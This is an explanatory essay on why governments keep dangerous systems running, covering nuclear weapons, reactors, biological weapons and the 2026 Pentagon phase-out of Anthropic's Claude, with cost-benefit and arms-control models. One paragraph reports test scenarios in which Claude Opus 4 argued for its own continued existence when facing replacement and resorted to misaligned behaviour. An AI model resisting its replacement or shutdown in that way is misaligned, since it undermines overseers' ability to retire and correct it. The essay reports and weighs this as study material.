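# Why states keep dangerous technologies running when their value is strategic

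## What it means to shut down a dangerous system that a state values

Governments own or rely on many systems that could do great harm, including nuclear weapons, power reactors, stocks of viruses and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence (AI) models. They have shut down some of these systems but kept others running for decades after experts warned about them, because those systems gave the state something it was unwilling to lose. How states weigh a known danger against such a benefit is an old question in arms control and nuclear safety, and a version of it arose in 2026 over an AI model.

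On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The next day the United States attacked Iran. US Central Command used Claude in the attack for intelligence work, target identification and combat simulations, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

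Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology gave extra time to the agency with the most to lose from stopping, the Pentagon. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months to remove technology already embedded in its platforms. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during those months. The government labelled the company a security risk on the same day that it demanded the company's continued help.

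The order came from a dispute over contract terms, not a finding that Claude was dangerous to run. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept limits. The seller, not the state, raised the question of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI is too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The episode is therefore good evidence of how a system's value to a state slows its shutdown, but we can learn little from it about how a state responds to a hazard it has recognised.

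### Strategic value and hazard

Strategic value is what a system adds to a state's security, bargaining power or essential supplies, as the state itself judges it. Military advantage is the most familiar form. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, says the strikes on Iran would have been impossible, or almost impossible, to carry out in that way without AI. Jones may be wrong, but the decision to keep a system depends on whether commanders and ministers believe something similar.

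A state gains bargaining power from having something to give up, as when North Korea traded a freeze at its Yongbyon reactor for fuel. Essential supply covers electricity, medical materials and anything else a population or an industry cannot quickly get elsewhere. Ukraine kept running the surviving reactors at Chernobyl for years after the 1986 accident for this reason. A single system can have more than one kind of value, and its price is a poor guide to any of them. Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). That is a small sum for the Pentagon, but it had still not finished removing Claude when its six months ran out at the end of August.

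Hazard means the harm a system could do through accident, leak, misuse or loss of control. A reactor can melt down, a laboratory can leak a virus, and a thief or a government can misuse a weapon. Loss of control means that the system acts outside its operators' command. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply the same categories to AI in *Catastrophic Liability*. An advanced system might escape control and pursue goals of its own, or someone might steal it and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI than for nuclear energy. This affects shutdown decisions because an official who wants to keep a system will find an uncertain hazard easier to discount than a benefit visible every day.

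### The stages of decommissioning

Decommissioning a system means permanently ending its use. This usually happens in stages, and governments often announce an early stage as though it were the last.

| Stage | Nuclear warhead | Power reactor | AI model | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Crews take it off alert | Operators halt the reaction but keep fuel, staff and licence | The provider stops answering requests | Everything needed to restart |
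| Retirement | The military withdraws it and puts it in storage | The owner ends generation for good and unloads the fuel | The provider closes the service and keeps the weights | Hardware, material or weights, and expertise |
| Dismantling | Technicians separate the explosives from the plutonium core | Workers take apart the vessel and buildings | Engineers strip the model out of the software built around it | Plutonium; spent fuel and waste; weights |
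| Destruction | Plants convert the plutonium into a form unfit for weapons | No full equivalent, since the waste needs storage | Every holder erases every copy | The knowledge of how to build another |

A phase-out, such as the Pentagon's six-month one, removes a system over a set period so that users can move to something else. The term describes how quickly the system is withdrawn but doesn't specify which stage the withdrawal will reach.

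The early stages of a shutdown appeal to governments because they keep the choice to restart open. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A reactor keeps nearly all of its option value when it is suspended and almost none once it is dismantled. But the ability to restart also makes suspension a weak safety measure, because whatever could go wrong before could go wrong again after a restart, and some dangers, such as stored fuel or a virus in a freezer, remain during the suspension.

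### What the stages mean for an AI model

Shutdown is harder to define for an AI model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. A deployment is a service that runs the model for particular users. Ending a deployment does not erase the weights, and even if one copy is erased, the model can still be run from any other.

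A model can also run on systems that its developer doesn't operate. Military operators in the Middle East used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir, and The Next Web (2026) noted that it was unclear how Trump's order applied to such deployments. In the commercial market, Anthropic's public schedule, *Model deprecations*, sorts models into active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, while requests to a retired model fail. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon's Bedrock service and a version managed by Google have their own retirement dates, so a model retired on one platform can still be in daily use on another.

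A retired AI model may still exist and even remain in use. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring them back. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. The company usually retires models to free capacity, since the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number, and hazard has little to do with the decision.

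Unlike a reactor, an AI model might try to prevent its own shutdown. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and when the testers left it no other option, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic counts this among the safety risks of retiring models. The tests were contrived and do not establish that a deployed model would obstruct its removal, but they mean that shutting one down may need its own safety planning.

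Withdrawing a model completely may not reduce what its users can do if another system provides enough of the same benefit to replace it. In February 2026 the Pentagon had few such substitutes for Claude, which until recently had been the only model of its kind approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other vendors, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. Michael called sole reliance on one model a mistake. The military changed suppliers but kept using AI in war, so Claude's removal would have achieved nothing for anyone who objected to that use.

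### Who takes part in the decision

The people who operate a system know the most about its faults and usually need it for their work. The agency above them owns the system or holds the contract, and its budget and mission are tied to it. A political leader can overrule both the operators and the agency, but depends on the agency to carry out the order. There is generally also a wider constituency of agencies, contractors, workers, regions and users who lose if the system closes.

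A state owns its nuclear weapons, but several parties shared control of Claude. Military staff operated the model, Palantir had built it into a platform, the Pentagon held the contract, and a private company, Anthropic, owned the weights. The Pentagon could therefore stop using Claude but could not retire it. Anthropic could in principle have cut off the supply early, though Trump's threat gave it a strong reason not to.

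An outside regulator has legal power over a system that it does not own, run or depend on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this power over American power reactors but not over American warheads. Courts become involved when someone disputes an official's power to act. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling concerned the treatment of a supplier.

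The people exposed to the harm have the least influence over the process, and the law sometimes sets in advance how much of the harm they will bear. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain, however much damage the accident does.

Shutting down a dangerous system involves foreign states, whether or not they are invited to take part. A rival may keep its own version of the system, a neighbour may lie downwind of it, and an ally may rely on it for protection. States therefore need verification, a way to check that another state has really given something up. Without it, a government may carry out a unilateral shutdown, giving up its own system while rivals keep theirs, without knowing it.

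### Nuclear history as evidence about AI

Most of the evidence on how states give up dangerous systems comes from nuclear weapons and reactors. These have existed since the 1940s, many kinds of government have had them, and states have given up enough of them to allow comparison. Whether any of this evidence applies to AI is disputed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and, above all, could do harm on a global scale. The works also describe important differences: AI is software and hard to monitor, it develops far faster, private firms lead its development whereas governments led the early nuclear programmes, and there is no shared sense of its danger like the one that followed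 Hiroshima.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is the fullest recent critique of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It makes three arguments. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas the most consequential use of fission is the bomb. Second, a few states can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no input they can withhold in the same way. Chips come closest, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Third, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude old warhead changes how others treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, also warns that equating AI with nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking.

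Kierans and colleagues answer part of this by comparing AI with civil power reactors, a useful technology with rare and catastrophic failures, and leaving out the arms race. This addresses the complaint that AI is not a weapon, but not the problem that a model can be copied as easily as a file, while a reactor cannot. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its potential for irreversible, global harm, but observes that models spread easily once their weights are out, and doubts that treaties can keep pace. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI if it carries serious risk, takes substantial resources to acquire and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The largest models, trained in data centres, fit that description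 better than a small model on a laptop.

Hatz defends much of this research by arguing that it never needed a close resemblance between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and offers warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and some scholars conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will also be rejected. Hatz's argument supports using nuclear history for concepts and warnings, but gives less support to using it for predictions.

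Many of the critics' objections concern a non-proliferation regime for AI modelled on the nuclear one. The comparison is stronger for the narrower question of why governments keep a dangerous system, because defence ministries, heads of government, contractors and foreign rivals shape the decision in both cases. A ministry that fears falling behind an adversary will reason in much the same way about a warhead and an AI model.

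Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but no one can prove that the last copy of an AI model's weights is gone. Because models are privately owned, the state may not control the ones it depends on. Models are also replaced much faster than reactors, which run for decades. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. Rapid replacement should make any single model easy to give up, since a successor is usually close behind. But it should also make the capability harder to give up, because its value rises by degrees and a rival might always be about to acquire a slightly better system.

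### Which cases reach the record

Historical cases have further weaknesses unrelated to AI. Hatz notes that scholars who argue from nuclear history often rely on a single case, cannot rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise, and may be working from a biased surviving record.

The historical record of shutdowns is biased in two directions. When an agency closes an ageing plant because a better one has opened, and nobody objects, historians have little to study. Well-known cases tend to be the ones in which something exploded or governments fought in public, so a collection of them will make shutdown look harder than it usually is. Secrecy biases the record the other way, because if officials conceal a hazard or avoid learning about it, the system is never recorded as a danger that a state chose to tolerate. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear governance before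 the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. Without the tsunami, outsiders might never have studied that habit. No one knows how many similar cases ended without an accident, so no one can say which bias is larger.

The record of AI shutdowns is also skewed. Anthropic's schedule lists nineteen model versions retired between November 2024 and August 2026, each with a named replacement. Counting these as shutdowns would make giving up AI look routine, even though users always had another model to use. The removal of Claude from the Pentagon is well documented because a company and a president argued about it in public, while a classified model withdrawn over a fault might leave no public record. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how often states keep dangerous systems running or how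 likely a particular government is to shut one down.

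## When keeping a dangerous system running looks like the better choice

A government can know that a system is dangerous and still have sound reasons to keep it. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on how large the danger is, what the government would lose by closing the system, and how much of the possible harm it takes into account. A short formula puts these quantities together. The government keeps the system running for another year if

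v + r·d + k > s·p·H

The left side is the total the government would lose over the year by closing the system. The right side is the harm the government expects if the system stays open, counting only the part it takes into account.

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Strategic value of the system over a year, whatever rivals do | 2 |
| r | Chance that a rival keeps an equivalent system | 0.8 |
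| d | Extra loss over the year from lacking the system if a rival has one | 6 |
| k | Cost of closure, expressed as a yearly amount | 1 |
| p | Chance of a disaster in a year | 0.02 |
| H | Harm the disaster would do | 1,000 |
| s | Share of that harm the decision-maker takes into account | 1 or 0.3 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real system. The unit could be a billion dollars or any other common measure of gain and loss.

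The loss d arises only if a rival has an equivalent system and the government does not. Multiplying d by r gives the expected loss before anyone knows what the rival will do. Closing a system costs money whenever it happens, so the closure cost k is only the amount the government would save by waiting. Delaying closure for a year saves about a year's interest on the bill. At 5 percent interest, a bill of 20 gives a k of 1. If the bill grows with delay, as it may when a building decays, the saving shrinks and can turn into a loss.

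With these numbers the left side is 2 + 0.8 × 6 + 1, or 7.8. A government that takes all of the harm into account (s = 1) compares this with 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, and closes the system. A government that takes only 30 percent of the harm into account (s = 0.3) compares 7.8 with 6 and keeps it. The two governments agree about how dangerous the system is and what it is worth, and differ only in s. With these values, a government keeps the system if s is below 0.39.

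The rival accounts for 4.8 of the 7.8 on the left side. If a verified agreement removed the rival's system, r would be 0 and the left side would fall to 3, which is less than the expected harm of 6. The government would then choose closure even at s = 0.3, without caring any more about the victims than it does now.

### Why governments count only part of the harm

A government that takes great care of its own citizens can still have a low s, because an accident may also harm people in other countries, and the government may give that harm no weight. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A disaster harms both rivals equally, so a rival that counts all of its own loss counts only half of the total. In the example above, an s of 0.5 would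 be enough for closure, because 10 is greater than 7.8. But if three countries shared the harm equally, a government that counted only its own third would put the expected harm at 6.7 and keep the system.

Short terms of office have a similar effect. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, a leader who serves four years has a 92 percent chance of leaving office before any disaster happens, but would face the costs of closure at once. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 45 percent. Discounting, which gives less weight to gains and losses further in the future, also favors keeping the system running. Pindyck (2006) calculates in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that a benefit of $100 arriving in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2 percent. At 4 percent, it is worth $14. Economists disagree about the right rate, so the case for closing a system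 whose worst dangers lie decades ahead can depend on a technical choice that few people notice.

Legislators sometimes lower s deliberately, as the US Congress did for reactor owners with the liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act.

A decision-maker may also count too much of the gain. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both distortions in its model of a firm that controls a risky technology. The firm may suffer less than society if the technology proves harmful, or collect an outsized share of the gains if it proves safe. A public agency whose budget and standing depend on a system can be in the same position. It may value the gain at 5 when the country as a whole values it at 2, which affects the decision in the same way as a lower s.

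### When society is right to keep a dangerous system

We can test whether society should keep a system by setting s to 1 and counting society's gains and losses instead of the agency's. The system in the example fails this test, since its expected harm of 20 is greater than 7.8. A government that keeps it because s is 0.3 serves itself at the expense of the people exposed to the danger. But if the yearly chance of disaster were 0.3 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected harm would be 3, and even a government that counted all the harm would be right to keep the system.

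Closing a system can also create new dangers, and the comparison should include them. The substitute may do harm, as when coal plants replace a reactor. Dismantling a weapon or moving spent fuel also exposes workers to risks they would not otherwise face.

Nuclear deterrence is the most important argument of this type. Its supporters hold that nuclear weapons prevent wars, because no government will attack a country that can destroy it in return. If they are right, a state that gives up its weapons lowers the risk of a nuclear accident but raises the risk of a war that could be far worse. Suppose an arsenal carries the expected accident harm of 20 a year from the example, but also cuts the yearly chance of a war from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent, and that the war would cause harm of 3,000. The arsenal then prevents expected harm of 30 a year, which is more than the 20 it causes, so society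 is right to keep it. This reasoning does not require a selfish government, since the calculation includes the full harm to accident victims as well as to the people the war would have killed. Supporters of deterrence can also point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The deterrence argument is weak because it depends on how much an arsenal reduces the chance of war, which nobody can measure. If the reduction were half a percentage point instead of one, the expected harm prevented would be only 15, and the state should give the arsenal up. No one can rerun the decades since 1945 without nuclear weapons to check, and luck could also explain the record since then. The argument also justifies less than its users often want. Once an arsenal can survive an attack and strike back, extra warheads increase the risk of an accident and do little more to deter anyone. The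 argument also doesn't justify keeping a badly designed warhead if a safer one would deter just as well.

Keeping a system can be right from one country's standpoint and still leave the world worse off. A military advantage for one state is a disadvantage for another, so someone adding up gains and losses across all countries would count little of d. In the example, that would reduce the left side from 7.8 to about 3. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the expected harm is 5, so keeping the system would benefit the country but harm the world overall. This objection doesn't apply to deterrence if it prevents wars, because both sides gain from avoiding a war, but it does apply to a system whose main purpose is to get ahead of a rival.

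### The value of waiting before closing

The formula treats each year separately, but a permanent closure also removes the choice to run the system later. Economists have studied this problem in private firms. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms stay in business for long periods even when prices have dropped well below operating costs. Dixit had shown in 1989 why this can be rational. An owner who closes a business that is expensive to reopen gives up the chance to profit if conditions improve, and so should close only when the losses outweigh that chance. For the same reason, an investor should wait for prices well above cost before starting. Between the price that justifies closing and the price that justifies starting, owners carry on with whatever they are already doing.

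Suppose that running a system brings a net loss of 3 this year. Next year it will bring a net gain of 15 with probability 0.3, or a net loss of 8 with probability 0.7. The owner will find out which before next year begins and can close the system then, but can never reopen it.

- Closing now is worth 0.
- Committing to run for both years is worth −3 + 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 8, or −4.1.
- Running this year and then deciding is worth −3 + 0.3 × 15, or +1.5, because the owner closes if the news is bad and avoids the loss of 8.

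The owner should therefore run the system at a loss for a year, even though a plan to run it for two years would be bad. A defence ministry can reason the same way about an expensive weapon in a quiet period, if a rival might rearm and the ministry could not rebuild the weapon in time.

This reasoning supports keeping the ability to run a system, but not necessarily running it. If the owner could suspend the system and restart it next year at no cost, it would avoid this year's loss of 3 and keep the 30 percent chance of gaining 15, so suspension would be worth 4.5. Suspension is still better than running if its cost plus 0.3 times the cost of restarting is less than 3. Officials who want to keep a system running to preserve their options should have to explain why suspending it would not do so. This would be hard to explain for an AI model, because storing the weights costs very little compared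 with running the service. Officials might reply that during a suspension staff would lose their skills and other software would change until the model no longer worked with it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting brings no gain when further information cannot reduce the uncertainty. The owner in the example knows when it will get the news and how it will respond. An agency that asks for another year every year, without saying what finding would lead it to close the system, takes on the risks of waiting and gains nothing from it.

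Dixit's result also has exceptions. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, finds that a firm may quickly abandon research projects with unpredictable outcomes as their prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit from them. The option argument is therefore more reliable for an established power plant or weapon than for an experimental programme.

### Irreversible harm as a reason to close early

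A catastrophe can be at least as permanent as a closure, which reverses the argument about waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, argued that uncertainty should make people more reluctant to take a step they cannot undo.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. In each of two periods, a society chooses whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it, and development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on something unknown, θ, which becomes known when that period starts. A society that preserves the land at first can look at θ and then pick the better use, so its expected second-period benefit is

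E[max{B(preserve, θ), B(develop, θ)}]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. If it had to choose the second-period use in advance, it could expect only

max{E[B(preserve, θ)], E[B(develop, θ)]}

Someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. The gap between the two averages is the option value, which a society loses if it develops the land at once.

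The OECD gives the example of a forest that its owner can preserve or convert to farmland. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Waiting and then converting it is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who commits at the start to preserving the forest can expect 190. An owner who waits to find out, and then preserves a valuable forest or converts an ordinary one, can expect 230. The option value is the difference, 40.

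Fisher proves that this option value has the same mathematical form as the one Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments. The two arguments lead to different conclusions because the permanent step is closure for the factory owner and development for the forest owner. With a dangerous system, either choice can cause permanent loss, since closing it may destroy an ability the state cannot rebuild, and running it may destroy a city.

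Pindyck describes the same conflict in environmental policy. Money spent on reducing pollution cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but some pollution damage is also permanent, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck explains the second reason with a "bad-news principle". A government can relax its limits if pollution turns out to be less harmful than people feared, but it cannot remove what has already built up if the harm turns out to be worse. Similarly, an operator who suspends a reactor or weapon can restart it if a study finds that it is safe, but an operator who keeps it running during the study cannot undo an accident.

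Suppose that, in the earlier example, running the system this year also carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that does harm of 100 and destroys the system. Waiting is then worth −3 − 2 + 0.98 × 4.5, or about −0.6, so the owner should close at once. With these probabilities, any accident that does harm above about 70 would reverse the earlier advice, and the harm of 1,000 in the first example is far above that.

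The evidence on whether sunk costs or lasting damage matters more is mixed, and most of it comes from climate economics. Pindyck reviews models that leave out catastrophe and finds that several favour moving slowly, because the sunk cost of cutting emissions outweighs the lasting damage from a short delay. Models that include catastrophe can favour earlier and stricter action, but only if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on emissions. If it doesn't depend on them at all, cutting emissions does not reduce the risk. Pindyck also warns that these models mostly assume their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.

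For a shutdown, then, p should be the amount by which closing the system lowers the chance of disaster. Unloading the fuel from a reactor removes nearly all the risk of a meltdown in that reactor. Destroying one laboratory's stock of a virus reduces the risk much less if other laboratories keep theirs.

Option value may also matter less than the share of harm that a government takes into account. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified some extra conservation. This effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Few studies have measured option value in this way, and a result about forests may not apply to reactors. If it does, arguments about whether to wait for more information will often be less important than the argument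 about whose losses count.

### Learning while the system runs

Operators can learn things from running a dangerous system they would not learn by leaving it idle. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes and research continues. The first reveals faults that appear only in use, but it exposes people to those faults. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

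Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm can expand a technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. This works because a firm usually has little reason to go slower than the limit unless it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option to stop, and in both cases its caution also benefits society. Under their assumptions, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to carry out when the time comes.

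Their model assumes that no one can scale the technology back down, so it applies to decisions about expanding a system, not about when to close one. But it does suggest an option that the keep-or-close formula leaves out. A government that is unsure about a system can hold it at its present size while learning more. That would be a poor compromise if the system were already large enough to cause the disaster.

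### Disagreement about the chance of disaster

The formula uses a single value of p, but experts rarely agree on one for the most dangerous systems. At s = 1, the decision in the first example changes at p = 0.78 percent. An official who puts the yearly risk at 0.5 percent will therefore keep the system, and one who puts it at 2 percent will close it. Even thirty years without a disaster would do little to show which official is right, because the probability of such a record is 86 percent under the first estimate and 55 percent under the second.

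A government that cannot tell which official is right can still decide before they agree. If it gives the two estimates equal weight, the average risk is 1.25 percent and the expected harm is 12.5, which is well above 7.8, so it should close the system. In practice, uncertainty often keeps a system running, because it runs until someone decides to stop it. The agency that runs the system may also supply the risk estimate, and it has a reason to prefer a low one.

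Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The OECD suggests that waiting can still help if it reveals something about the odds. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) takes a much stricter view of dangers that could permanently ruin humanity. It treats the harm as infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any benefit, and multiplying probability by harm no longer helps anyone decide.

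Permanent ruin is worse than a large accident, and a formula that treats it as just a bigger accident may understate it. But if H is infinite, any chance of ruin is too much, and the rule forbids every activity with even a remote connection to catastrophe. It also gives no answer when both choices carry some chance of ruin. Supporters of deterrence believe this is true of keeping nuclear weapons and of giving them up.

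A finite H may be enough to justify a great deal of caution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes. Their case does not need longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who will live in the far future. They object that one prominent longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, a policy that a democratic government could not adopt.

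The formula also assumes that closing the system makes the government safer, which would not be true in the situation Tan models. Each rival expects that if it holds back, the other will go ahead, and a disaster would harm both equally whoever caused it. A rival therefore faces the same harm whether it goes ahead or holds back, so the harm does not affect its decision. Tan finds that a larger disaster even widens the range of conditions in which both rivals go ahead despite an expected loss.

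Nuclear deterrence does not have this structure, because a nuclear war usually starts with someone's decision to attack, and a government can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything, while AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If a government believes that its rival will create the same danger anyway and that coming second means losing almost everything, it has no reason to stop alone, however large the disaster would be.

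## The fear that a rival will keep its own

A government may keep a weapon because its rival has one, even when both would prefer that neither did. If both gave up their weapons, neither would risk losing a war or having to make concessions because only the other was armed with one. But a state that secretly kept its weapon while the other destroyed its own would gain an advantage, so each government wants to inspect the other's laboratories and bases before it gives anything up. Negotiations often fail because neither wants the other to look too closely.

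The fear that a rival will keep its own system does not always stop a state from closing one. A state that would lose very little by going without can close its system whatever the rival does. If the systems are too large to hide, each state can tell whether the other has closed its own without sending inspectors.

### Why states refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom allow unrestricted inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that states fear cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not building weapons by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they like.

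Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In a simplified form, which ignores the discounting of later gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[q + t(1 − q)]·L ≥ q·G − c

Here q is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and t is the chance that the other state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. L is what the cheating state loses when the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and c is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. It includes the case where the work succeeds, because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once.

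Suppose that q is 0.1, L is 10, G is 60 and c is 1. The state then keeps its promise only if t is at least 44 percent. If the state is better at building the weapon, so that q is 0.15, t has to be at least 76 percent. An agreement with a technically skilled state therefore needs closer monitoring.

Closer inspection raises t, but it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, that state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so the other state refuses to open its sites that far. If this limit is 60 percent in the example, only the first agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without such a limit the two states could always find an acceptable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

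Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so his fear that inspections would endanger him was reasonable, but senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

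Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for his disarmament. But it is well documented that a state with nothing to hide can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

Inspections often risk exposing a state's weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Inspections would have shown France that Britain could not honour its promise to defend it against Germany. Britain, the United States and other naval powers managed to limit battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them.

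Negotiators can sometimes reduce what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one production site, a sensor checked whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence, which the leaders were willing to expose.

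The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show what share of the races better inspection could have prevented. Because Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, their work shows that the problem is real and recurs in very different periods, but not how often it decides the outcome.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons alone

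On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced at Fort Detrick, the centre of American germ warfare research, that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did not wait for the Soviet Union or anyone else to do the same. The declassified record suggests that he could act alone because his advisers thought the country would lose almost nothing by giving them up.

The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates the president's foreign and military policy, summarised the arguments that October. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects with confidence or confine them to the target. Biological weapons were also poorly suited to retaliation, because the victim would need time to notice the attack and strike back, and the enemy population would then take more time to fall ill. In an all-out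 war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

Keeping the weapons also cost money because biological agents decay. The military had been spending $800,000 to replace 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease. The war in Vietnam had also made chemical and biological weapons a target of public criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a collection of the documents, shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected that criticism to grow. His department, which owned the programme, later recommended keeping only defensive research. Among the agencies, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still objected.

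Fear that biological weapons would spread was another reason to give them up. The National Security Council's staff noted that biological agents were relatively cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, so it had little to gain from developing a cheap means of mass killing that others might copy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision, and the day after announcing it he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it.

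The same review came to a different conclusion on chemical weapons. Nerve agents act fast enough to be useful on a battlefield, and American officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in Europe in both chemical attack and defence. Some argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack too, but Laird's department recommended keeping a chemical force for retaliation, and the United States kept its stockpile, which later took decades to destroy. The two decisions involved the same officials, year and nuclear arsenal, but differed in how useful the weapons were and what was known about the rival's. The comparison is therefore better evidence than the biological decision alone that expecting to lose ground to a rival can stop a state from closing a weapons programme.

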